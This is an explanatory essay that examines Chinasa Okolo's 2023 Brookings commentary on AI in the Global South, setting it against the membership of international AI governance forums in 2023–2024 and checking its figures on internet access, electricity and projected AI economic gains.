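# Chinasa Okolo's "AI in the Global South" (Brookings, 2023) and the dispute over who makes AI rules

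## Who was making international AI rules in late 2023

*AI in the Global South* is a short commentary by the computer scientist Chinasa T. Okolo. The Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington, published it on 1 November 2023. Okolo asks governments in Africa, Latin America and other poorer regions to build their own AI skills, infrastructure and rules, and asks the countries that dominate AI policy to include them in roundtables, working groups and advisory bodies. Some of those bodies were only days old. The UN Secretary-General had announced an advisory body on 26 October, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and the first AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park in England on 1 November. Okolo cites the order by name and refers to initiatives of the UK, the OECD and the UN, so the obvious comparison is between the commentary and the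 membership lists from those two weeks.

Okolo came to policy from research on the people who use AI. According to Okolo's curriculum vitae, a computer science doctorate at Cornell University was finished in 2023 and a Brookings fellowship began that August. The dissertation concerns AI explainability in the Global South, or how to explain an AI system's output to people new to the technology. Okolo and colleagues also did fieldwork in rural India, asking community health workers what they thought of AI-enabled health apps. These workers have to judge tools designed by people far away, which can easily lead to the question of who writes the rules for such tools. Okolo had also been helping to draft the African Union's AI strategy since June 2022.

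### Governance, Global South, Global Majority

AI governance means the laws, standards, agreements and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. In late 2023, international AI governance consisted mostly of principles, codes and declarations without legal force. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which dates from May 2024, as the pioneering binding instrument. Influence over the earlier, non-binding texts still mattered because lawmakers borrow from them. Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint*, notes that definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, ended up in European Union law.

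"Global South" is a political grouping and only loosely a geographical one. It excludes Australia and usually includes India, which is north of the equator. In her commentary, Okolo uses the term for countries in Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, among others, and takes many of her examples from India, which is in none of those regions. Critics object that the label covers countries with little in common, and there is some support for this in the AI literature. Kerry's list of Global South countries includes Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are richer than much of Europe. *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (Chan, Okolo and colleagues, 2021) excludes India from the Global South when counting online data workers but includes it when counting corporate research labs.

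In later work Okolo prefers the term "Global Majority". Okolo and Raji apply it to countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities have been racialised as ethnic minorities. The newer term is better in that it describes people by their number rather than their distance from a richer North, but it is just as imprecise. Nigerians are treated as a racial minority more in Britain than in Nigeria, and the definition includes Saudi Arabia, which does not seem economically marginalised. China fits awkwardly under either term because it has the wealth of AI resources that the rest of the group lacks.

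The number of Global South countries at Bletchley Park depends on how the term is defined. Of the 28 countries there, eight are in the regions that Okolo's commentary lists. Including China, India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates brings the total to thirteen.

### The OECD, the Global Partnership and the G7

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019 as a recommendation to governments on trustworthy AI. Okolo and Raji count four of its members as part of the Global Majority: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico. They also name Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay as non-members that have adhered to the principles. Egypt is the only African country in either group. Non-members that adhere accept a text the members have already agreed, which is a weaker position than helping to draft it.

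The Global Partnership on AI grew out of a 2018 statement by the G7, seven large, rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). According to Kerry, it eventually brought together 29 governments and outside experts to put principles for responsible AI into practice. India and Mexico were founding members, and Brazil, Argentina and Senegal joined later. Of the forums rich countries had started, it gave Global South governments the most regular standing, but it focused much more on carrying out principles than on writing them.

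The G7's most consequential AI work of 2023 was the Hiroshima process, which its members ran among themselves under Japan's presidency. On 30 October it produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing the most advanced AI systems. Kerry traces the code to the Japanese project, talks between the United States and the European Union, and promises that the White House had obtained from leading developers. No Global South government took part in any of these as a member. A wider "Friends Group" of 53 nations endorsed the results on 2 May 2024, six months after the G7 had issued them. Kerry thinks the system is more open than its critics allow, and points out that the G7 gives African Union leaders and others "indirect participation" by inviting them to its summits. Those guests can give their views, but the members still decide the wording.

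Global South governments had already taken part in making international AI rules before 2023, through UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO has 194 member states and adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. Its process was the broadest, but few or no Global South governments took part in the processes closest to the companies that build the most powerful AI systems.

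### The summit at Bletchley Park

The British summit was about "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced then in existence. The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said it would bring together "a small number of countries", academics, companies and civil society groups that had already thought about the subject. Choosing participants on that basis favours those with research institutes and AI ministries, whatever the organisers intended.

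Even so, the guest list was broader than the G7's. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) carries the names of 28 countries and the European Union. From the Global South, broadly drawn, they were:

- Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, from Africa
- Brazil and Chile, from Latin America
- China, India, Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore, from Asia
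- Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

No Caribbean or Pacific island state attended the summit. Chile was a late addition, still missing the day before the opening from the list of confirmed governments in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The same document names 46 academic and civil society organisations, overwhelmingly British and North American. They include Brookings, Argentina's National University of Córdoba, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, and a few bodies from China, Singapore and Abu Dhabi. The international organisations included the OECD, the Global Partnership, UNESCO and the Council of Europe, but not the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

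The governments welcomed "development-orientated approaches and policies" that could help developing countries build AI capacity, but pledged no money for it. Their agenda for frontier AI was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop national policies to deal with them.

On the second day, a smaller group met to discuss testing new models before and after release. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union as participants: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies present were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. None of the African, Latin American or South Asian governments that had joined the declaration took part. The reasoning was that governments would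 have frontier models "developed within their countries" evaluated and, where safe, share the results with other countries where companies would deploy the models. A country without a frontier developer might therefore receive findings. The participants added that they would "look to support" testing capabilities with developing-country partners, as appropriate.

Kenya and Brazil joined the public declaration in November 2023, but they were not in the smaller meeting that discussed what companies should do before releasing a model. This is the best evidence from that month that a government could be present without having influence. It does not prove that either government asked to be in the smaller meeting, or that attending would have changed anything.

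### The UN advisory body and the American executive order

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, gave the concentration of AI expertise as one reason for creating the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. He said this expertise sat in "a handful of companies and countries" and that this could deepen global inequality, according to the United Nations' *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*. The body was to build scientific consensus on risks, help put AI to work for development and strengthen international cooperation, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body* (2023). It first met on 27 October 2023, with preliminary recommendations due by the end of the year and final ones by the summer of 2024.

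The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists 39 people. By nationality, twelve came from Asia, including the Gulf and Israel, twelve from Europe, including Russia, six from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, three from the United States and one from New Zealand. The remaining member was the Secretary-General's technology envoy. This is a far wider geographic spread than any G7 or OECD committee could have.

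Counting members by nationality somewhat overstates the Global South's representation. James Manyika was listed under Zimbabwe but was a senior vice president at Google, and Abeba Birhane, listed under Ethiopia, was an adviser at the American Mozilla Foundation. Nazneen Rajani, one of two Indian members, was a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. All members served in a personal capacity, so even Philip Thigo, an adviser to the Kenyan government, did not speak for Kenya. The body could only make recommendations, and any decision was up to the UN's member states.

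The American order, by contrast, was a president's instruction to federal agencies, mostly about domestic matters. Okolo focused on its international part and asked the White House to "deliberately seek participation" from the Global South in carrying it out. The order's wording, available on the US government's document service GovInfo, may explain her request. Section 11, "Strengthening American Leadership Abroad", directed the Secretary of State to expand engagement with "international allies and partners", chiefly so that they would better understand American policy, and to encourage them to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had made. It also directed the Secretary of Commerce to work with key allies on technical standards.

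Two of the section's tasks concerned developing countries. The State Department and the US Agency for International Development had a year to publish an AI in Global Development Playbook, which would adapt an American risk-management framework to conditions abroad, and to develop a Global AI Research Agenda, which had to cover the effects of AI on labour markets in different countries. Both would extend American guidance to other countries. The section allowed the agencies to consult the governments concerned but did not require it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the US Code.

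### The Santiago Declaration

Global South governments were also making their own proposals for AI rules in 2023. Brazil's Congress was considering a bill to regulate AI, and China launched an international governance initiative. The clearest case of a joint text came from Latin America and the Caribbean, whose ministers and senior officials met in Santiago, Chile, on 23 and 24 October, a week before the Bletchley summit.

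Twenty countries signed the resulting declaration. InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists them, including Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Cuba, Jamaica, Saint Lucia and Suriname, and says the aim was a common regional voice in AI governance. Of the twenty, only Brazil and Chile were at Bletchley Park the following week.

The *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), issued by the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe, closely anticipates Okolo's complaint. The ministers warned that developing countries' capacities and priorities had been absent or poorly represented in the bodies that coordinate and govern technology worldwide. They credited this point to the UN Secretary-General's earlier roadmap for digital cooperation, so it was already official UN language. They also wanted the people of the region to take part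 in AI research and development, not merely to produce raw data or do low-value manual annotation.

The declaration draws on the UNESCO recommendation and, as Okolo and Raji note, adopts all ten of its principles. The signatories agreed to begin studying whether they needed new laws, called for shared computing infrastructure, and favoured coordinated positions in international debates. Their firmest decision was to set up a working group, led by Chile, to prepare an intergovernmental council on AI for the region. The declaration did not bind companies or require states to legislate, but neither did the Bletchley Declaration.

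The OECD's policy database records a second summit in Montevideo in 2024 and a third in Santo Domingo in June 2026, where governments approved a roadmap for 2026–2027. The news site SciDev.Net reported in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* that the governments also made the working group a permanent body.

### Inclusion and power

In 2023, Sumaya Nur Adan wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation invited to the Bletchley summit, that AI governance discussions should include the Global South. Okolo and Raji cite Adan's observation that frameworks centred on the Global North, such as the OECD principles and the EU's AI Act, were gaining momentum without most Global Majority countries. The worry is partly that once enough governments and companies have organised themselves around a text, latecomers can adopt or ignore it but will struggle to get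 it changed.

Chan, Okolo and colleagues had already gone further, arguing that including more people in AI development can leave the distribution of power unchanged, and that power itself should be redistributed. Because wealth tends to generate more wealth, they expect the owners of AI systems to collect most of the gains from everyone's participation. They borrow the term "participation-washing" for cases where the mere fact that people took part lends a project moral legitimacy.

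Their evidence comes from two kinds of work. The first is data labelling, in which people tag images, text or sound so that a model can learn from them. Workers at Samasource, a company that hires labellers in sub-Saharan Africa, earned about $8 a day, while the company made $19 million in 2019. They concede that $8 may be a living wage in some places, but object that the job teaches few skills and offers no path to advancement, so a labeller can spend years in the AI industry without gaining any more say in its direction.

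The other kind of work is corporate research. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 62 AI labs belonging to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, in which 68% of the labs were outside the United States but 68% of the staff were inside it. Only four of the labs were in Africa. When companies opened labs there, they tended to recruit the directors from their own or rival offices abroad, as Google did in Accra and Microsoft in Nairobi. A country can therefore gain an AI lab while people from elsewhere still decide what to study there.

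All of this concerns how AI is made. A diplomatic forum differs from a labelling firm or a laboratory because governments have votes and can withhold consent, unlike a labeller paid by the task. The paper touches on rule-making only briefly, calling for local people to help decide the values in AI ethics declarations, which it describes as heavily Western. But the mechanism applies fairly well to a summit where thirteen Global South governments joined a declaration and all but one of them were absent from the next day's meeting on safety testing.

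## What the commentary argues and how well its evidence holds

Okolo had co-written that critique of participation two years earlier, but the Brookings commentary has little about power. It is mostly about development: what AI could do for poorer countries, what holds them back, and what their governments should do. Only a few sentences are about who makes international rules.

### Uses, communities and company labs

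Okolo begins with AI projects in farming, health and education. Researchers have built tools that spot diseases in bananas and cassava, and imaging systems that monitor farms and forests in Brazil. A project in rural India uses predictive models to keep expectant mothers in a telehealth programme. Others aim to help clinicians in Ghana deal with antimicrobial resistance, interpret fetal ultrasounds in Zambia, identify at-risk students in Colombia and improve the English of Thai students. Okolo describes the purpose of each project but not its results, so the list shows that people are applying AI to local problems, but not that it has raised harvests or improved diagnoses. This is enough to support her claim, which is only that AI "stands to help".

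Okolo also praises grassroots groups for keeping AI development close to what local people need. Masakhane and Ghana NLP build datasets and translation tools for African languages that have little digital text. Deep Learning Indaba, Data Science Africa and Latin America's Khipu hold conferences and workshops where researchers learn from each other. All these groups could also supply experts to the international forums, but she does not make that connection.

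The last group of opportunities is company laboratories. IBM opened a research lab in India in 1998 and later added labs in Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. Microsoft came to Bangalore in 2005 and to Nairobi and Lagos in 2019, and Google opened labs in Accra in 2018 and Bangalore in 2019. Chan, Okolo and colleagues had treated such labs as a sign of how little control host countries gain. In the commentary, Okolo calls them "one step" forward and cautions only that they need infrastructure and skilled people to survive.

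### Electricity, harm and data work

The first obstacle is infrastructure. AI developers need a lot of data and computing power, and many Africans lack electricity, let alone an internet connection. Okolo cites World Bank data showing that 80.7% of city dwellers in sub-Saharan Africa have electricity but only 30.4% of rural people do. The rural figures are 98.3% in South Asia and 96.5% in Latin America and the Caribbean, so the lack of rural electricity is much more an African problem than one shared across the Global South.

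Household electricity is also rather indirect evidence about who can develop AI, because that depends more on data centres and money. Okolo and Raji's later chapter has more relevant figures. Almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States, and they cite a forecast that training a prominent model will cost $1 billion by 2027.

Okolo then says that concerns about harm from AI in health care, employment and policing have mostly focused on the West and left out how AI may affect the Global South. She gives no figure or example to support this. Her next point is slightly at odds with this claim, because it relies on recent coverage of harm to workers in East Africa and South Asia.

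Those workers label data or moderate content for companies abroad. Okolo names Sama, formerly Samasource, whose wages Chan and colleagues had discussed, and Scale AI. She is concerned here less with pay than with the graphic material to which the work has exposed labellers and moderators, and she reports fears that this exploitation could get worse. It is the commentary's clearest case of people in the Global South being harmed by AI systems that others own. A government could act on it alone, through labour law, but a company facing stricter rules in Kenya could move the work to another country. This is a good argument for common international standards, though Okolo does not make it.

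Okolo also warns that a lack of "robust data protection and AI policies" could lead to more misuse as AI spreads. This is too sweeping a description of the Global South, since Brazil, Kenya and South Africa all had general data protection laws by 2023, although laws that regulators barely enforce might not count as "robust".

### The argument about rule-making

"AI in the Global South" calls for Global South countries to have a place in international discussions of AI in five sentences, one in the summary at the top, three together in the introduction, and one at the end of the passage on harm. The last says that these governments "must also be prominently represented at the table". None of the five states outright that a forum has excluded anyone. Near the end, Okolo even urges Global South countries to "continue participating" in international collaboration, so she evidently thought they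 were already taking part to some extent.

The reader has to piece the argument together from different parts of the text. It goes roughly like this:

1. Most AI development has happened in the West.
2. Most discussion of AI's harms has been about the West too.
3. AI law is at an early stage everywhere, so governments can still shape it.
4. Governments that are absent while others shape the rules will end up with rules that do not fit their countries.
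5. The countries that dominate the discussion should therefore bring the others in.

Okolo's claim about where AI comes from is the best supported. The labs she lists in the Global South are all branches of American companies. But she names the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom as the traditional centres of research and leaves out China. Okolo and Raji correct this in their chapter, reporting that China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%.

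It was also true in November 2023 that AI law was at an early stage. Okolo mostly uses this to make a different point, that Global South countries have time to protect themselves by passing their own laws. That is a reason to legislate at home even if no foreign forum ever invites them.

Okolo assumes that countries absent from rule-making end up with rules that suit them badly, but gives no example of an international AI rule that suits a poorer country badly, or of a change that a Global South government wanted and could not get. Okolo and Raji partly fill this gap. They report critics' view that the EU's data protection law, now a model worldwide, suits poorer countries badly because their social norms, economies and capacity for enforcement are different. They also describe the African Union's AI strategy of July 2024, in which environmental harm is one of four main types of risk. This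 category covers electronic waste, carbon emissions and the threat that data centres pose to water supplies, and Okolo and Raji link it to Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil. The EU's AI Act instead sorts risks by level, from unacceptable to minimal. This contrast is fair evidence that African governments write a different kind of text when they do the drafting.

The European example also exposes a problem with the remedy. EU rules spread because companies and lawmakers elsewhere adopt them (the "Brussels effect"), but only EU institutions vote on them. A Kenyan expert on a UN advisory body could influence the AI Act only indirectly, if at all, as when EU lawmakers used OECD definitions. That influence would depend heavily on which forum the expert joined.

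### What Okolo asks of each side

Okolo asks far more of Global South governments than of anyone else. She wants them to:

- draft AI strategies and move towards enacting them
- pay for data centres and cloud computing that do not depend on Amazon, Google or Microsoft
- train researchers and developers, and encourage them to stay
- teach digital skills in primary and secondary schools
- keep investing in ordinary social services while they build up AI

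Some of this had already begun. Under its Digital Economy Blueprint, Kenya plans to add coding and online safety to school curricula. Okolo finds similar plans in eight other countries, including Jamaica and Malaysia, though many were still at an early stage.

Okolo's case for the cloud proposal is the weakest of the five. She says that independent infrastructure can help manage high computing costs, but large providers spread their costs over customers around the world, while a small country would have to buy its own hardware and power. She is more convincing when she argues that a government with its own data centres can more easily make sure that data stays within local law.

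Okolo asks only that the countries that dominate AI policy include the Global South in roundtables, working groups and advisory bodies. She does not say how to judge whether they have done so. She does not list which countries are missing from each forum, though such a list would have been easy to make for the G7 or the OECD, and she does not propose a rule for allocating seats or votes. The British government could have cited the presence of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda at Bletchley Park as evidence that it had already complied. The word "equitable" in her introduction suggests that she would want more than that, but she does not say how much more.

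The advice to Global South governments has a similar gap, because Okolo does not cost or rank her recommendations. The only large sum she mentions is for internet access. A finance minister in a country where most rural homes have no electricity would want to know whether to build a national cloud before or after the power lines. The closest Okolo comes to an answer is to warn that AI is no "panacea" and that spending on social services should continue alongside it. She could have said what she would do first, though she could hardly have costed a programme for dozens of countries in a short commentary.

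### Technology companies as threat, partner and donor

When discussing undersea internet cables, Okolo worries about "algorithmic colonization", the risk that large companies' interests will override those of the communities their technology affects. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft owned or part-owned around 30 of an estimated 485 cables in service, or about 6%. Many more were in development, so the concern is more about future ownership. Her main example of progress is 2Africa, a cable with 46 landing points in 33 countries. She does not mention that Meta is one of the companies behind it.

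Soon afterwards she recommends partnerships with outside organisations to build skills faster. Her examples are Nigeria's agreement with Microsoft on digital skills and Google's training programmes, which had reached nearly eight million people in Latin America since 2017. The two views are compatible, because a government could accept free training from Microsoft while keeping its citizens' data off Microsoft's servers. But Okolo sets no terms for such deals. She does not say who should choose the curriculum, or how a government could avoid training a workforce that knows only one company's products.

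According to a disclosure under the commentary, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft are "general, unrestricted donors" to Brookings, and donations did not influence the findings. There is little sign that they did, since Okolo advises governments to build alternatives to three of the donors' cloud services. She is less critical of the training schemes, repeating the number of people reached without saying what they learned.

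### The $100 billion for internet access

Okolo says the World Bank estimated that connecting "the 100 million Africans residing in remote areas" would take at least $100 billion, but this combines two separate figures. In the World Bank's *Achieving Broadband Access for All in Africa* (2019), $100 billion is the cost of universal, affordable and good-quality internet access across the continent by 2030, which would bring about 1.1 billion more people online. The 100 million are the people whom ordinary mobile networks do not reach, for whom the Bank suggests satellite and Wi-Fi. A second World Bank summary of the report (2019) also separates the two figures, and says the full programme would need nearly 250,000 new 4G base stations and at least 250,000 kilometres of fibre.

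Okolo's mistake makes connecting each person look eleven times as expensive as the Bank's figures imply. Divided among 100 million people, $100 billion is $1,000 each, but among 1.1 billion it is about $91. The correct figure would have served her better, since a government is more likely to pay $91 a person than $1,000. Neither figure affects the case for including anyone in a forum.

### The $1.7 trillion for the Global South

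The consultancy PwC forecast in 2017 that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030. Okolo says that only $1.7 trillion of this would go to the Global South, excluding China. She does not show how she calculated this figure, but it equals the sum of two rows in the regional table in PwC (2017), $0.5 trillion for Latin America and $1.2 trillion for "Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets".

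These regions only roughly match the Global South. Oceania normally includes Australia and New Zealand, so some of the $1.7 trillion probably belongs to rich countries. The "other" Asian markets, which exclude China and what PwC calls developed Asia, should include India and Indonesia. The true figure for the Global South without China is therefore probably somewhat lower than Okolo's, which would strengthen her point.

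Leaving out China makes a much bigger difference. PwC gave China and North America $10.7 trillion together and North America $3.7 trillion, which leaves $7 trillion for China. The Global South's share of the $15.7 trillion total is about 11% ($1.7 trillion) without China and about 55% ($8.7 trillion) with it. Okolo is open about the exclusion, which is reasonable if the question is how countries without China's resources will fare. But quoting the $1.7 trillion without saying that it excludes China will badly mislead readers.

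Dollar totals also make poor regions look worse off partly because their economies are small. PwC's percentages are a fairer comparison, and they still show a wide gap. The two poorer groups would gain between 5% and 6% of GDP, against 14.5% for North America and 26.1% for China. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reported the same forecast as good news, with Africa, Oceania and Asia "set to benefit".

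PwC made this forecast before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed, and it has since published another. According to Bizcommunity's *PwC's AI findings highlight potential 15% uplift in global economy by 2035*, AI could raise world output by up to 15 percentage points over a decade, but Africa's by at most 4.9. The newer forecast supports Okolo's concern that the gains will be uneven, but neither forecast addresses whether a seat in an AI forum would help even them out.

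### African internet use

Okolo says that internet use in Africa rose from 8% of people in 2011 to 36% in 2021. In November 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, published its latest estimates, which put internet use at 76% worldwide, 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones (ITU, 2026). Africa's figure is 42%, still the lowest of any region, as reported in AfriqueITNews' *Connectivité : L'Afrique reste la région la moins connectée au monde* (2026). Within Africa, 52% of people in towns and cities use the internet, compared with 23% in the countryside.

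The difference between 36% and 42% is not a reliable measure of growth over the five years, because the ITU revises its estimates for past years as new data come in. ITU (2024) gave 38% for 2024, but the ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) gave 36% for 2025, the same figure Okolo has for 2021. The 2026 edition puts Africa at 27% in 2020. If growth since then was steady, at 2.5 points a year, the 2021 figure would be about 30%. Okolo's 36% was therefore probably too high by current estimates, and Africa was further behind than she thought. The ITU also counts Egypt, Morocco and several of their neighbours among the Arab States, where use is much higher, so its figures for Africa do not cover the whole continent.

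Okolo's explanation for the low figure is a bigger problem than the figure itself. She attributes the figure largely to a lack of electricity and too little investment in cables, towers and base stations, yet most Africans who were offline already lived within reach of a signal. Ghana Business News' *Only 22% of population in sub-Sahara Africa uses mobile Internet services* reports a World Bank finding that, at the end of 2021, 84% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had 3G coverage or better but only 22% used mobile internet.

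Coverage has improved since then, but the gap remains. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, estimates that 9% of Africans now live outside mobile broadband coverage, down from 25% in 2019, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). According to a later GSMA report, covered by allAfrica (2026), networks reach 92% of Africans, but only 28% use mobile internet on their own device. The GSMA attributes this to the price of devices, poor digital skills and a lack of useful local content.

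Mobile operators have an interest in presenting their coverage as a success, and a weak signal is of limited use to someone who cannot charge a phone. The World Bank's 2019 plan still put nearly 80% of the money into building and maintaining networks, because it aimed to give everyone good access. But if the main barriers are now devices, skills and content, Okolo's advice to teach digital skills in schools has held up better than her emphasis on cables and towers.

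## 2024: exclusion is counted, and its importance is disputed

Ten months after Okolo's paper, the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI came close to listing the countries that AI forums had left out, which Okolo had not done. For its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body checked which of the UN's 193 member states were party to seven international AI initiatives. Seven states were party to all of them and 118 to none.

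### The count of 7 and 118

The sample covers initiatives that span several regions and do not belong to the UN:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the Global Partnership on AI's ministerial declaration (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
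- the ministerial declaration from Seoul, where the next AI summit took place (2024)

The seven states in everything are the members of the G7. The 118 in nothing make up 61% of the UN's membership. The remaining 68 had joined some initiatives but not all, and 44 of them had joined only one or two. The regional split is stark:

| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
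| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

The six African exceptions are Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. The eight Latin American exceptions are the OECD's four members in the region and the four other countries there that adhere to its principles, so no Caribbean island state is in any of the seven initiatives. Jamaica and Saint Lucia are among the 118 countries even though they had signed the Santiago Declaration, because the count leaves out regional agreements.

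The count of 118 countries in none of the initiatives is much more informative than the count of seven countries in all of them. Only G7 members can be party to a G7 statement, so no other country could be in all seven initiatives. Two more countries were in the other six, so without the G7 statement, nine countries would be in every initiative and 118 would still be in none. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes a newer count with a similar problem from an AI safety index. Only six of 40 countries had signed all five key safety declarations, but a country that signed four is hardly excluded.

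According to a footnote in the report, the sample also omits three UN texts: UNESCO's 2021 recommendation and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, one on safe and trustworthy AI and one on capacity-building. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, so adding either one would cut the number of states not involved in any sampled text from 118 to zero. Leaving the three texts out is reasonable when measuring participation in forums outside the UN. But the advisory body also claims that "whole parts of the world have been left out" of international conversations about AI governance, and the omitted texts contradict that.

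The count also overstates how inclusive the forums are, because it treats all participation alike. Egypt, which accepted the OECD's finished principles, counts the same as the members that wrote them. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay count as participants because they helped negotiate the Council of Europe convention, although Okolo and Raji report that none of them had signed it by July 2025. Okolo and Raji want Global Majority countries to help originate agreements, and object to inviting them to sign only after others have drafted the text. By that standard, far more than 118 countries lacked influence.

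### Kerry's case for small groups

Kerry, a fellow at the same Brookings centre as Okolo, criticised the count in August 2024, working from a leaked draft of the report. He accepts the figures but thinks they are no cause for alarm. He argues that G7 members took the lead because AI has advanced furthest in their countries, which gives them the most pressing need to act and the resources to do it. This fits the United States well, but only some G7 members are leading AI producers, and it does not explain why Italy is in all seven initiatives and China is not. The advisory body also notes that representation is uneven even among leading AI nations.

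Kerry also argues that small, like-minded groups act faster and achieve more than 193 governments with very different interests. His examples include the EU's AI Act, a Canadian bill, American agencies carrying out President Biden's executive order, and a first scientific report from a UK-appointed panel. The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025, and President Trump revoked the order that same month. Most of the examples are also domestic measures, so they are weak evidence of how quickly an international group can agree. The General Assembly, meanwhile, adopted its two resolutions within four months of each other. The resolutions are not binding, but neither is the G7's code of conduct.

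Kerry also says the count misses less formal ways of taking part, such as invitations to G7 summits and the Friends Group that endorsed the G7's Hiroshima code. He lists 19 Global South countries involved in one forum or another. The UN's sample already includes 16 of them. Counting the other three, Brunei, Laos and Thailand, would reduce the 118 to 115.

Kerry's best point is that the advisory body calls the need for global governance "irrefutable" but never establishes why. He agrees that AI calls for international cooperation, but wants a network of overlapping forums in which governments can form coalitions issue by issue and one forum can make up for another's failure. He borrows the term "polycentric governance" from the economist Elinor Ostrom, whose work only partly supports him. She found that lasting arrangements for sharing fisheries, forests and water usually let the people bound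 by the rules help to change them, but most of the 118 countries could not do that in the forums Kerry defends.

Kerry wants the UN to focus on access to AI and capacity-building, where its broad membership is an advantage. He accepts a UN office for AI as a facilitator, but opposes giving the UN a forum to shape national policies or a body to evaluate technical standards. He notes that both resolutions put development first, and that many member states care more about sharing in AI's benefits than about the safety questions that concern policy circles in rich countries.

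But access also depends on decisions made elsewhere. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) points to American export controls on advanced chips, which limit who can obtain the computing power to build frontier systems. A UN training programme cannot help much if a government cannot buy the hardware. Chesterman, who was the advisory body's principal researcher, also recalls that there was "no appetite and even less money" for ambitious new institutions when the UN discussed AI at its Summit of the Future in September 2024. A shortage of money would hurt capacity-building at least as much as rule-making.

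### The case for inclusion

One argument for including more countries is fairness. In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, Adan says that a system released in one country can spread misinformation or change employment anywhere, so people elsewhere should have a say in the rules. The United Nations report says that the main initiatives have neglected subjects that matter to some regions, including access to computing power, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict. This neglect is better evidence of exclusion than a count of signatures, since it concerns what the forums discussed.

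Giving a government a seat in an AI forum does not always secure fair treatment for its people, though. In *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, Anthony, Sharma and Noor describe a tool meant to detect welfare fraud in India that removed 1.9 million claimants from the rolls. A review of 200,000 cases found that 15,000 of the removals, or 7.5%, were wrong. Officials trusted the algorithm over claimants who brought documents proving their eligibility. A seat for India in an AI forum would have given these claimants little protection, because Indian authorities were themselves using the tool.

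Anthony and colleagues make a stronger case that people outside rich countries know about problems that rule-makers would otherwise miss. In Kenya, herders used an American image tool to check whether their cattle were malnourished. The tool had been trained on heavier Western breeds such as Holstein and Angus, and it repeatedly judged healthy Boran and Sahiwal cattle to be malnourished. In Tanzania, where more than 95% of roads are partly paved dirt roads, software trained on smooth American and European roads could not help the government decide which roads to repair.

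Both failures could be fixed without a treaty. The Tanzanian government worked with researchers to label pictures of the country's roads and train a new model on them. But the cattle tool exposes a gap in the principle, common in governance texts, that AI should be "explainable". The tool could have met that requirement if its developers understood how it reached its judgements, even though the herders harmed by its mistakes did not know which breeds it had learned from. Someone who knew of such cases could ask a standards committee to change the rule to specify who must receive the explanation.

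Chesterman thinks the strongest argument may be that AI rules have to be global to work, as with pandemics or terrorism, since companies and criminals can move to wherever the rules are weakest. Adan's example is software for designing biological agents. If one country lets someone publish a tool that helps people make weapons, the whole world is at risk. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) adds that countries such as India may one day build highly capable AI.

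The number of countries a rule needs depends on the risk. For software that anyone can download and run, nearly every country matters. As Kerry argues, a few governments could do most of the regulating for the most expensive models. The advisory body partly concedes this in a footnote, where it observes that a given AI system gets cheaper over time while the most advanced systems get more expensive. The governments that matter most for those systems already belong to some of the forums. Chatham House, a British policy institute, blames the lack of enforceable agreements on the United States, which does not want to constrain its companies, and on China, which will not let outsiders inspect its models. Giving seats to another 118 countries would not remove either objection.

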